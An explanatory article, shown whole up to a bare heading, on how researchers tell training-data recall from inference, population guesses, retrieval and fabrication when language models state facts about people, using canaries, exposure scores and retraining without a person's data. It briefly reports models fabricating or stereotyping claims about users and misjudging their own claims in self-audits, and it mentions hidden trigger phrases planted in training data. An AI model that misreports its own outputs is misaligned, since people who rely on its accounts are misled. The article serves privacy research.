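# Telling training-data recall from inference in what a language model says about a person

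## What a model can draw on when it describes a person

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built around large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. People ask them about job applicants, neighbours, former partners and themselves. The answer often includes a fact about the person, such as a home town or an illness, and that fact may be right for different reasons. The model may reproduce something its training data contained about that person, or infer the fact from an email the user pasted in. It may produce the most likely answer for anyone with that name. Or it may copy a line from a web page or from a note the product saved in an earlier chat. All of these can produce the same words, although the law on consent and liability may treat them differently.

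### Tokens, probabilities and log-likelihood

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It may always pick the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any one sample of it. An answer about a person is one sample, so a second attempt may name a different employer.

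The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.5 after "She speaks", and then gives "fluently" 0.2, the two-token continuation has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of a text x₁ … xₙ that follows a context c is

log p(x₁ … xₙ | c) = log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

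For the example, with natural logarithms, the log-likelihood is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the probability the model assigned to the text. Much of the evidence about recall comes from comparing log-likelihoods, either of a true and a false sentence under one model or of one sentence under two models. An extra token can never raise the sum, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length or an average per token.

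Training data and context both shape these probabilities. Training data is the text that developers use to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of memorization by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, describes the usual stages: pretraining on web pages, books and similar material, then tuning on example prompts and responses, then reinforcement learning from human ratings. Every stage changes the weights. Context, which does not change the weights, is all the text that the model receives when it answers, including the question, any pasted document, earlier turns of the chat, search results and saved notes.

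Text in a model's context can later become training data for another model, though. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

### One sentence, four sources

Halina Brzostek-Lowe, an invented example, is a dental nurse in Leeds who grew up speaking Polish at home. A chatbot produces the true sentence "Halina Brzostek-Lowe speaks Polish."

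Suppose a clinic's online newsletter reported that a woman interprets for its Polish patients, and a developer collected the page along with millions of others to train a model. If the model can state this fact because of that page, this is training-data recall, meaning that training data about a person made the model able to produce a fact about her. The training data need not state the fact outright. Hartmann and colleagues give the case of training documents that describe A as a student of B, and B as a professor at university X. A capable model can then answer that A studies at X, though no document says so. That still counts as recall in the sense used here, because documents about A made the answer possible.

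Now suppose that no training document mentions Halina. A colleague pastes one of her emails into the chatbot and asks it to describe her. The email doesn't say which languages she speaks, but it mentions that she spent an hour on the phone with her grandmother in Łódź, who speaks no English. The model infers that Halina speaks Polish. Deriving a fact from a text that does not state it is called contextual inference. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of a request for help with a sick-leave email, from which a model can infer the sender's role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. Contextual inference does use training data, since the model must have learned what people speak in Łódź, but it doesn't need any training data about Halina.

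If the email is also removed, the model has only the question of what languages Halina Brzostek-Lowe speaks. Her first name and half of her surname are Polish, and a model would give the same answer for almost anyone with a similar name. This is a population guess, an answer that follows from a name, a format or general frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues mention that models often guess a person's nationality from a name. A population guess can be right nine times in ten and still carry no information about the individual beyond what the name implies.

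Finally, the chatbot may run a web search, find the clinic's newsletter and place its text in the context. Or Halina may have told the chatbot about her Polish last month, and the product may have saved a note. In either case, the model only has to repeat text in its context. The same newsletter would have produced recall if it had been in the training data, so finding a matching page online doesn't show how the model got the fact.

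### Saved notes and search results

Retrieval is the easiest source to remove in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls every word of the context, but it is hard to rule out in a commercial product. OpenAI says ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account, and it may add remembered details to a search query, which makes the search results depend partly on earlier chats. It sometimes lists sources under an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may leave out some of what shaped the response.

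Even a "temporary" chat can use existing notes unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Gemini has a similar layer. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes "context packing", in which software selects and condenses pieces of a user's emails and photos because the whole collection would not fit even in a context of a million tokens. A privacy notice that Google updated in October 2026 also lists chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the data it collects.

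A saved note may have started as an inference. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes from ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember, save or forget something. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's full history, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the note read "User likes Nirvana." Some ratings may be too low because GPT-4o never received the files that users had uploaded. When the model uses an inferred note in a later answer, it is retrieving a conclusion that the software drew earlier.

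### Recall in the same words, recall in new words, and fabrication

Verbatim recall is output that matches a passage of the training data word for word. According to *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), it is the most popular notion of memorization in the research literature. It is easy to check by searching the training data for the string. Factual recall is output that states a fact from the training data in different words. If a newsletter in the training data read "Our nurse Halina Brzostek-Lowe will interpret for Polish-speaking patients on Tuesdays", then "Halina speaks Polish" is factual recall, and a search for copied strings will miss it. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, calls this kind of output approximate memorization and notes that it is especially common in larger models.

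A model's failure to produce a fact does not prove that the fact is missing from its weights. Hartmann and colleagues point out that tests based on output find only what known prompts can extract, so they underestimate what the weights contain.

Fabrication is a claim with no basis in the context or in training data about the person. Unlike a population guess, it also lacks statistical support, though the boundary between the two is blurry in practice. To measure how common both are, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a fictional user and asked for things like a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. A separate model judged each of 143,616 claims against the three facts. On average, it classed 10.5% as stereotypes, which used a group average in place of evidence about the individual, and 31.1% as fabrications. Because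 models make unsupported claims this often, specific, confident detail about a person is weak evidence of recall.

A single answer can also mix recall and fabrication. For *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers trained models on diary entries by named individuals, then asked for every entry by one of them. Models without sufficient scale often returned the wrong number, leaving out real entries or adding invented ones. So it makes more sense to ask about the source of each claim than the source of the whole answer.

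### Why a right answer does not reveal its source

As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the central difficulty is that a correct answer to a factual question does not show whether the model memorized it, reasoned its way to it, or hallucinated it and happened to be right. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that answer from retrieved documents. If a document was also in the training data, the model can produce text that looks faithful to the document while drawing on its weights, and a reader cannot tell from the output which source it used.

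The harder a correct answer is to guess, the stronger it is as evidence. "Speaks Polish" is very weak evidence in Halina's case because her name appears in the question, the email and the search result, so the model could have made a population guess each time. Her phone number would be much harder to guess. Hartmann and colleagues consider it unlikely that a model would produce a personal identifier, or a long passage of verbatim text, through reasoning or hallucination. A correct phone number therefore probably came from recall or from the context, such as a saved note or a search result.

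### Asking the model how it knows

The obvious shortcut is to ask. But the reply is more generated text, and it too needs checking.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" They then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge, and recorded the label with the higher summed log-probability. In this simple setting, the labels were mostly as expected, with "context" when the document named Paris and "knowledge" when it was a remark about snow.

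Next the researchers edited the model's cache, the internal numbers it keeps for text it has already processed. They did this after the model answered and before they asked about the answer's source. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the source the model reported. Copying in the cached question and answer from a run with a different kind of document changed the reported source every time, even though the wording of the document, question and answer stayed the same.

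So the report does depend on something left over from answering and is not pure invention. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether that leftover records that a relevant document was available or that the model used it. They also kept only the runs that had started with the expected report, so their figures do not measure how often such reports are accurate. The labels are also too coarse for questions about people, because "knowledge" covers both information from a newsletter about Halina and a guess from her surname.

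Models find it harder to tell their own words from the user's as a conversation gets longer. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six open models either repeat a word from the user or supply one of their own, then asked them which they had done. When asked immediately, the models identified their own words every time. When asked only after a whole block of word pairs, they averaged 48% accuracy for their own words and 66% for the user's, where chance is 50%. Their stated confidence no longer predicted whether a judgment was right once the researchers controlled for other factors. A model that guesses something about Halina early in a chat could later treat that guess as something the user said.

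Sun and colleagues had models audit their own claims about users. Qwen3-8B marked 13% of its claims as stereotyped or fabricated, while the judge marked 48.7%. Kimi-K2.5 overcounted, marking 58.2% to the judge's 43.1%. Within a single model, the audit was somewhat useful for identifying the worse-supported answers, scoring between 0.58 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing models by their own audits would be a mistake, because models that marked fewer of their claims tended to do worse, though this trend is uncertain with only 12 models.

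Consistency is also weak evidence that a model's self-description is specific to that model. In the tests reported in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' statements about themselves were highly stable, but the statements fit other models about as well as they fit the model that made them.

### Two words with several meanings

The words "memory" and "inference" cause confusion because researchers use them in different senses. Monteiro and colleagues use "memory" for what a chatbot saves from a user's conversations, and they explicitly exclude information in the weights. Lin uses it for the weights, the context and external storage. Monteiro and colleagues use "inference" for a conclusion that the user did not state. Other privacy researchers also use it for attributes that a program extracts from text that states them, and engineers use it for any run of a trained model. From here on,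 "recall" refers to training data, "saved notes" to what a product stores from chats, and "inference" to contextual inference. The exception is "membership inference", the established name for a statistical test of whether a given document was in the training data.

### Changing one source at a time

The general test is to change one source, hold the others fixed and see whether the answer changes. To test for recall, researchers compare models that differ in their training data, either by planting invented records (canaries) or by retraining without a person's data (data ablation). For contextual inference, they delete the mention of the grandmother from the email and ask again. For a population guess, they replace Halina's name with another Polish name that belongs to nobody. If the answer is still "Polish", the name was enough to produce it. For retrieval, they switch off search and saved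 notes. A changed answer is good evidence that the altered source mattered, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because two sources may each have been sufficient. For example, a model trained without the newsletter may still answer "Polish" because of the surname.

Holding the other sources fixed is difficult. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built prompts from Wikipedia passages so that only one source could supply a missing name. They first tested whether a model could produce the name without the passage, using three prompt formats. If any format worked, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model could get it only from its weights. If all three failed, they left the name in, so the model could get it only from the passage. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled roughly half of the names. However, the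 names a model knows tend to come from passages about better-known things, and the wording of the passages partly reflected this. Simple classifiers that read only the passages could partly tell the two sets apart, scoring about 0.65 to 0.67 where 1 is perfect.

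## Planting invented records in the training data

Developers can control the sources of an invented fact much more easily than those of a fact about a real person. Suppose a developer invents a woman, gives her a random nine-digit customer number, and adds a sentence with that number to the training data. No website gives her number, and nothing about her name makes one number more likely than another. If the trained model then ranks the right number first among the billion possibilities, without any hint in the prompt, the planted sentence is the only plausible explanation. Such invented records are called canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

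### How a canary test works

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) sets out the procedure for the small language models of the time. The tester writes a format with a blank, such as "The random number is ___", and fills the blank at random. The tester then adds the completed sentence, called a canary, to the training data, usually along with other canaries repeated different numbers of times, perhaps one copy of some and a thousand of others. Next, the tester trains the model with exactly the settings planned for the real one, because settings affect memorization. Two of the models in the paper reached almost the same accuracy but differed greatly in how strongly they had memorized a canary. Finally, the tester compares the probability the model gives to the planted value with the probabilities it gives to other values that could have filled the blank.

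A log-likelihood would be hard to interpret without those unused values for comparison. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Random values in a fixed format largely avoid this problem, because none of them is inherently more likely than the others.

Carlini and colleagues turned the comparison into a score called exposure. List every value that could fill the blank, from the most to the least probable under the model, and find the planted value's rank. If R is the set of possible values, then

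exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

A nine-digit number has 10⁹ possible values, and log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is 29.9 − log₂ 1, or about 29.9 bits, which is the maximum. At rank 1,000, its exposure is 29.9 − log₂ 1,000, or about 19.9 bits. The median exposure over all possible numbers is 1 bit.

The formula measures how much guessing the model saves an attacker. Without the model, finding the number takes half a billion guesses on average. An attacker who works down the model's list needs only as many guesses as the number's rank. Exposure is 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the first figure divided by the second. Long secrets have too many candidates to score them all, so testers estimate the rank from a sample or from a curve fitted to the scores.

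In one experiment, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first. The runner-up differed by a single digit and was about fifteen times less probable. But a model won't necessarily write the number that ranks first. The most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, and the planted number began with 2, so software that always picks the most likely character would have produced something else. Exposure can detect traces of training data that an ordinary user would never see, so a separate test is needed to find out what the model would show that user.

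The number of copies needed for recall depends heavily on the rest of the training data. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence with a Social Security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model of about 600,000 parameters (weights) on it. The model completed the number when given its first two to four digits. They also planted phrases of random words up to 10,000 times among a billion sequences of words used to train Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Even at 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10, which puts a phrase in the top thousandth of the candidates and is far too low to extract it.

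### Invented biographies in the Hubble models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran the experiment at a scale closer to that of modern chatbots. They trained four pairs of models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training text. In each pair, they trained the "standard" model only on web text and the "perturbed" model on the same text in nearly the same order, with test records inserted between documents. The insertions replaced less than 0.1% of the tokens. To keep the duplicate counts accurate, the researchers first deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the records.

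Software generated the invented people from a template. One of them, Dora Sloan, is a competitive diver from the United States, born in Phoenix, Arizona, on May 15, 1968. Her biography also gives a university, an email address and a long random identifier. The software picked a nationality first, then a name, birthplace and university to match, so that the records would look plausible. It generated birthdates, email addresses and identifiers at random. It then randomly assigned each biography a duplicate count of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256.

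The number of copies of each biography was random, so biographies with many copies were not systematically easier to guess than the others. The standard models, which were trained on none of the biographies, still predicted nationalities from names with some success. The perturbed models had also learned the biographies' shared template from training on many of them, so they gave higher probabilities than the standard models even to biographies that were not inserted. The fair baseline is therefore a perturbed model's accuracy on people with zero copies, and only accuracy above it is evidence of recall about an individual.

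Wei and colleagues varied how much information about the person the prompt included. When asking for Dora's university, the fullest prompt gave the rest of her biography, with a blank where the university belonged. Another stopped at the blank, a shorter one gave only her name and nationality, and the shortest was "Dora Sloan is an alumni of". For most facts, the model either chose from ten candidates by log-likelihood or wrote the answer itself, but the fullest prompt worked only with the list of candidates. The researchers call the name-only prompt the strongest attack because the attacker needs to know the least, although it was much less successful.

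The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% correct after only 16 copies when given the fullest prompts, but its accuracy dropped considerably when it was given only the name. So someone who already has most of a person's record can often get the missing item out of the model, while a user who knows only a stranger's name is less likely to succeed. The fuller prompts also give the model more to infer from. For example, a birthplace of Phoenix makes American nationality very likely, and a correct answer on that basis is contextual inference. The zero-copy biographies also help separate inference from recall here, because the model can make the same inference about people it has never read about.

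The models recalled some facts from a biography more readily than others. The random identifiers are the clearest case of recall, since nobody could guess one. The models could pick the right identifier from a list, and could write it out when the prompt contained the preceding biography. When the prompt contained only the name, they wrote a generic sentence instead, so a name-only test would have missed the identifiers. They produced email addresses under every prompt format. They did surprisingly poorly on occupations. Given the name and nationality, they picked the right occupation from the list less than half the time, even at duplicate counts where they nearly always got most other facts right.

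### Corpus size, timing and rewording

With the same number of duplicates, the models trained on 500 billion tokens recalled less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and it fits the weak result for Smart Compose. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized from fewer copies than the smaller ones.

Memorization also depended on when the copies appeared in training. Six additional models, each with 1 billion parameters, received the insertions during only part of their training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. In versions saved during training, recall rose as the copies arrived and faded once they stopped. When the copies came in the last quarter, testers could extract more than from a model that had received them throughout. Developers usually shuffle their data, so whether a page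 about a real person comes up early or late in training is largely luck, regardless of when the page was written.

Two articles about the same person seldom use the same words, so exact copies poorly imitate how most real people appear online. For two further models, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write a different paraphrase for every copy of a biography, and checked that each version kept all the facts. With the fullest prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was 89% accurate, compared with 100% for the one trained on exact copies. With only the name, it was more accurate than the exact-copy model, at least at high duplicate counts. The researchers conclude that varied wording builds a stronger memory of the meaning, while repetition builds memory of the exact text. However, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not write the facts out at all.

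This result may matter more for real people than the headline figure of 16 copies, because a user curious about someone often has only a name, which is when the paraphrases helped.

### A trait that the training data implied

The biographies state every fact that the tests cover. Wei and colleagues also planted conversations that only imply the facts. These came from Personachat, a dataset in which two crowdworkers chat while playing assigned characters. The researchers gave one speaker in each chat a random username. FloodBassoon371, for instance, calls dancing "my ticket to fame" and can't stand country music. The matching character sheet, which the researchers left out of the training data, describes an amazing dancer who cringes at country music.

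When given a username and ten character sheets to choose from, the models scored close to chance (10%). They did better when given a sheet and ten usernames. The best result was 34%, from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, for chats with 64 copies. That prompt included an extra line in which a chatbot asks the user for a self-description.

Part of the gap between the two versions may come from the scoring. To choose a username, the model scores the same sheet ten times, each time after a different username, so only the username can change the score. To choose a sheet, it scores ten different texts. Some of them will be more ordinary English than others, and that difference can outweigh a weak association with the username.

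A correct match counts as recall, but it can also require something like contextual inference, from remarks in a chat to a trait the chat never states. However, "country music" appears in both the chat and the sheet, so a simple association between a username and a few words could have produced some of the correct matches without that inference. The chat test is therefore good evidence that the models retained some trace of the person, but much weaker evidence that they had inferred what the person was like.

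### Choosing the secret

The type of secret also affects the result. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. In one, they appended short canaries to chat transcripts. Rare tokens left the strongest trace, followed by tokens that a reference model considered very unlikely, then random tokens. Raising the number of copies from one to 16 doubled the measured risk for a rare token.

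Teaching a model facts it could use to answer questions took far more text. Bordt and Pawelczyk started with four texts about fictional but realistic entities and had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase each one 10,000 times. A control program adjusted how many paraphrases went into the training data based on the model's score on a set of test questions. By the end, it had inserted 26 million tokens, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The comparison with canaries is rough, since the paraphrases may have been less informative than natural text. Still, a few copies of a string can leave a measurable trace long before a model can answer questions about its subject.

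Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared types of canary for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller collection of text. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma3 12B on the Enron emails, a public archive of one company's correspondence. For each type of canary, they planted 3,000 examples and held back another 3,000 as a control. Some canaries were strings of random tokens, some were real emails, and some were template-based descriptions of invented people, such as Kim Wells, a 55-year-old clinical embryologist with an address and a phone number. Others were emails written by a model at high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more frequent.

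The best canary depended on the test. For membership inference, very odd generated emails gave the strongest signal, and purely random tokens gave a weaker one until each canary had 30 copies. For reconstruction, in which the model received 50 tokens of a canary and had to produce the next ten, moderately odd emails worked best. Testers therefore have to choose a canary that suits their purpose. An outlier shows something close to the worst case, while a canary that resembles the users' own emails may give a lower reading but is better evidence about people with similar data.

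However, natural text has a serious weakness as a canary, because a model may be able to complete it without having read it. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed 1,000 sequences from the training data and found that the model still completed 74.4% of them word for word. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models during training, notes that when a model appears to have memorized text after a single reading, it has often reconstructed the text from a template, which it could not do with a random number.

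### When the training input already shows the secret

Copies of a secret in the training data can have very different effects depending on the text around them. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned models on pairs of an input and a desired reply. In one task, the input was a customer's question to a bank, and the reply classified the question and repeated the customer's name and a four-digit reference code. The input showed the code in some training runs, while in others the researchers blacked it out. The reply always contained the code, so both kinds of run trained the model to write it.

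At test time, the researchers hid the code from every model. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the maximum exposure is 13.29. The median exposure for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached that maximum by 16 copies when the training inputs had hidden the code, but stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies when they had shown it.

The models that had seen the code in their training inputs had learned to copy it. When the researchers put a different code in the test prompt, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new code every time. A likely explanation is that copying already produced the right answer in training, so linking the code to the customer would have helped little. Inputs that disguised the code, in one version as a chain of fruit names standing for the digits, generally gave results in between.

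A tester who had left the code in the prompt would have seen correct answers and might have reported memorization where there was almost none. Testers can check for recall by hiding the code and for copying by swapping in a different one. The same precaution applies to any kind of cue. A duplicate count alone is also weak evidence of what a fine-tuned model has memorized. Two companies could train on the same number of copies of a customer's code and get opposite results because only one left the code in the training inputs.

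### Position in training and the effect of other canaries

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied where in training the canaries appeared. In the following results for GPT-OSS-20B, each canary had eight copies, with its code hidden in the training inputs. The learning rate sets how much training adjusts the weights.

| Position of the eight copies | Median exposure, constant learning rate | Median exposure, falling learning rate |
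|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The model has less time to forget copies that appear late in training, but if the learning rate is falling, it may hardly change when it trains on them. The Hubble models also had a falling rate, yet late copies still left the stronger trace. Their rate never dropped below a tenth of its peak, which may partly explain the difference. We therefore can't assume that later copies are generally riskier.

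A canary's exposure can also rise because of the other canaries in the training data. GPT-OSS-20B reached a median exposure of 3.36 in a run where every canary had four copies, but canaries with four copies reached the maximum of 13.29 in a run that mixed duplicate counts. The total number of canary copies differed between these runs, but a more tightly controlled test gave a similar result. In that test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, learned codes from screenshots. When the researchers kept one group of canaries unchanged and added others with eight or 16 copies, median exposure for canaries with a single copy rose from 4.11 to 6.99.

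This seems to contradict two earlier checks. Wei and colleagues trained three models on one broad type of insertion each, and the results closely matched those of the model that received all the insertions. Bordt and Pawelczyk gave a partly trained model the data for one experiment at a time, measured the outcomes of the others, and found no significant interactions.

The checks and the OpenAI results are probably compatible. Both checks compared very different kinds of material, such as maths problems and hidden trigger phrases, while the OpenAI canaries shared a format and a task. Learning to produce one customer's code may make the next one easier to learn. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn about experiments that target similar behaviour, and they found dependence between related benchmarks. Training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on its harder counterpart by 6.2 percentage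 points. The Hubble models' familiarity with the biography template is a milder case of the same effect. A canary's exposure depends partly on the whole set of canaries, and real personal data has no equivalent set with a known composition.

### From planted people to real ones

Wei and colleagues made the most direct check on whether these results carry over by planting real biographies beside the invented ones. They used the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights cases, which describe the people who brought the cases. When the prompt contained the preceding text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens again came close to 100% after 16 copies, so the high figure for the invented people was not just a product of their template. But the researchers still controlled the number of copies, and they could not run the name-only test on these texts.

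Nobody knows how many copies of the clinic newsletter that mentioned Halina, the dental nurse, are in the training data. If the page appeared once in a large web collection, the Hubble results suggest that a model would probably not recall it. Even a statistical test of whether a biography had been in the training data did little better than chance for single copies. If several directories and local news sites had repeated the fact in their own words, the paraphrase results would be the better guide, and a question giving only her name would be more likely to reveal the fact. With fine-tuning, however, one copy among 10,000 training examples was enough to leave a trace in the screenshot experiment.

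Wei and colleagues trained on at most 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. More text should dilute each record, but larger models need fewer copies of a record to memorize it. Experiments on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters can't settle which effect is stronger in the largest models now in use.

Information about a person can also reach a model through text generated by another model. Mitchell and colleagues had their fine-tuned model generate 100,000 emails and then trained a second model on them. Tests on the second model still detected canaries that had appeared only in the first model's training data, and the second model could even complete some of them. The signal was considerably weaker than in the first model, but it means that a search of a model's training data could fail to find a person's original record even though that record had influenced the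 model.

One possible way around the problem is to attach canaries to real records, as *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) proposes for models that generate artificial health records. Each patient's record receives one of two labels at random. After deliberately excessive training on 1,000 patients, the model assigned high probability to the right label for most of them. As the paper points out, this shows that the model had memorized arbitrary labels for patients, but not that anyone could extract their medical histories.

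Schwarzschild and colleagues are similarly cautious. They consider random codes a reasonable stand-in for Social Security numbers or addresses, but a much worse one for abstract facts about a person. "Speaks Polish" is an abstract fact. Random codes make recall easy to prove, but they don't show how often a model recalls something as ordinary as a language. Also, only someone who controls the training data can run the test, and they have to plant the codes before training.

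## Retraining without a person's data

In data ablation, a developer removes what the training data contains about one person, trains a second model in the same way and asks both models the same question. Developers can use this to investigate an answer that a finished model has already given about a real person, which they can't do with canaries. The two models in each Hubble pair also differed in a known set of records, but their developers had invented or chosen those records and added them to the training data.

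Hartmann and colleagues explain why the comparison needs a second model. They discuss attribute inference, in which someone who knows part of a person's record uses a model to fill in the rest. A correct guess may mean only that the model has learned which attributes tend to go together. If a model trained on the same data without that record can't make the guess, that is evidence that the first model memorized the attribute.

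This makes Halina's Polish a poor test, since her surname alone suggests it. The day she interprets is a better one. The clinic newsletter lists it as Tuesday, and a model trained without the newsletter would name the right working day only about one time in five.

### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measurement. The counterfactual memorization of a training document x is

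mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M(A(S), x) is a score for how well that model predicts x. E is the average over subsets and over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. For M, the researchers used the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly given the true preceding tokens. If models trained with a document get 80% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 50%, the document's counterfactual memorization is 0.30.

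Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of individual documents by training many models on random subsets of the data. Each document was in some subsets and missing from others, so for every document the researchers could sort the same models into those trained with it and those trained without it, then compare the two groups' averages. Training two models that differ in only one document works less well, because the random variation between training runs is usually larger than the effect of one document, and every new document would need another pair.

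The researchers trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. Each model received a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. To check whether 400 models were enough, the researchers compared the rankings of documents produced by separate groups of models. With 96 models in each group, the rankings already agreed closely.

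Unusual text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, tables and pages in several languages. One news item in capitals scored 0.65. Reports of specific events, which are more likely to name a private person, generally came next. A story about a Texas student whose school had withdrawn his suspension scored 0.28. Two notices about stock options, nearly identical except for the company and the figures, scored only 0.04, because models that had never read them had learned the template from other notices. The hardest texts also scored low, since even models trained on them couldn't predict them.

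These models began to overfit after about five of their 60 passes through the training data. Large models usually make far fewer than 60 passes through most of their data, so the results are a better guide to which texts models memorize most than to how much a modern chatbot memorizes.

### Why one document is the wrong unit for a person

A model can learn what a document says even if the document has a low score. Among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). The sampling partly explains this. If each model trains on a random quarter of the documents, a training set that lacks the original has a 25% chance of containing any given near-duplicate. With five near-duplicates, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. If five local news sites had copied the newsletter about Halina, the newsletter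 could score close to zero even though the models had learned the fact well.

For a question about a person, it makes more sense to hold out all of that person's data together. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes a similar approach for reward models, which score possible answers according to human preferences. The researchers held out whole users rather than single preferences, partly so that a user's other choices couldn't reveal the missing ones. Training was so expensive that they could hold out each preference only five times, so they warn that their estimates may vary a lot.

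### Varying the training data and the prompt

Retraining measures the effect of a person's data for a particular prompt, and the effect may differ for another prompt. Imagine a study of 1,000 nurses. Each nurse has a web page that states her home town and has written an email that hints at it. The researchers train one model with the web pages and one without, then ask both models for each nurse's home town, with and without her email in the prompt. The accuracies are as follows.

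| | Email in the prompt | No email |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in the training data | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| No web pages in the training data | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Population guesses achieve the 0.1 accuracy in the last cell. Training on the web pages raises accuracy from 0.1 to 0.7 without the email but only from 0.6 to 0.9 with it, so recall adds 0.6 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Likewise, the email adds 0.5 for the model trained without the web pages and 0.2 for the model trained on them.

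Adding the separate effects together would overstate their combined effect. Recall alone raises accuracy by 0.6 and the email alone by 0.5, which makes 1.1, but the two together raise it by only 0.8. For some nurses, the model can get the town from either source, so removing one changes nothing. This means that no single percentage of an answer is "due to recall". An analyst could average each source's effect with and without the other, which gives 0.45 for recall and 0.35 for the email. These add up to 0.8, but the equal weighting is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't show how the model produced any particular answer.

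Training on the web pages cut the share of wrong answers from 90% to 30% when the prompt left out the email, and from 40% to 10% when the prompt included it. The gain in right answers was larger without the email (60 percentage points versus 30), but the proportion of errors removed was larger with it (three quarters versus two thirds). The smaller gain is therefore not evidence that recall works less well when the email is there. A claim about the effect of recall should say which prompt it applies to and how the researchers measured the effect.

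### Open-book and closed-book tests

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in real training runs. In one test, they gave each patient in a set of medical case reports an invented code, such as ZYRA-4927, and fine-tuned models to produce the diagnosis from the case and the code. They then tested the models with the case in the prompt ("open book") and with only the code ("closed book"). Each code appeared in a single training example, so the closed-book prompt contained no medical evidence. A model might still be right by luck if it named a common diagnosis, so they compared its scores for patients in its training data with its scores for other patients.

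Another test shows that training data can lead a model to either infer or recall. The researchers created files about invented job applicants, and an unstated rule determined each applicant's portal number from six details in the file. With an easy rule, the models learned to work the number out, and they had memorized almost nothing if training stopped when they were predicting unseen files best. With harder rules, the models never found the pattern and linked the numbers to applicants' names and IDs instead. This fits OpenAI's finding that models memorized far less when the training inputs already showed the customer's code.

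Memorization also depends on training time. When the researchers trained past that stopping point, memorization kept rising until they had made roughly ten times as many passes through the data. If the model with Halina's page trains for longer than the model without it, the comparison will mix the effect of her page with that of the extra training.

### How much to remove

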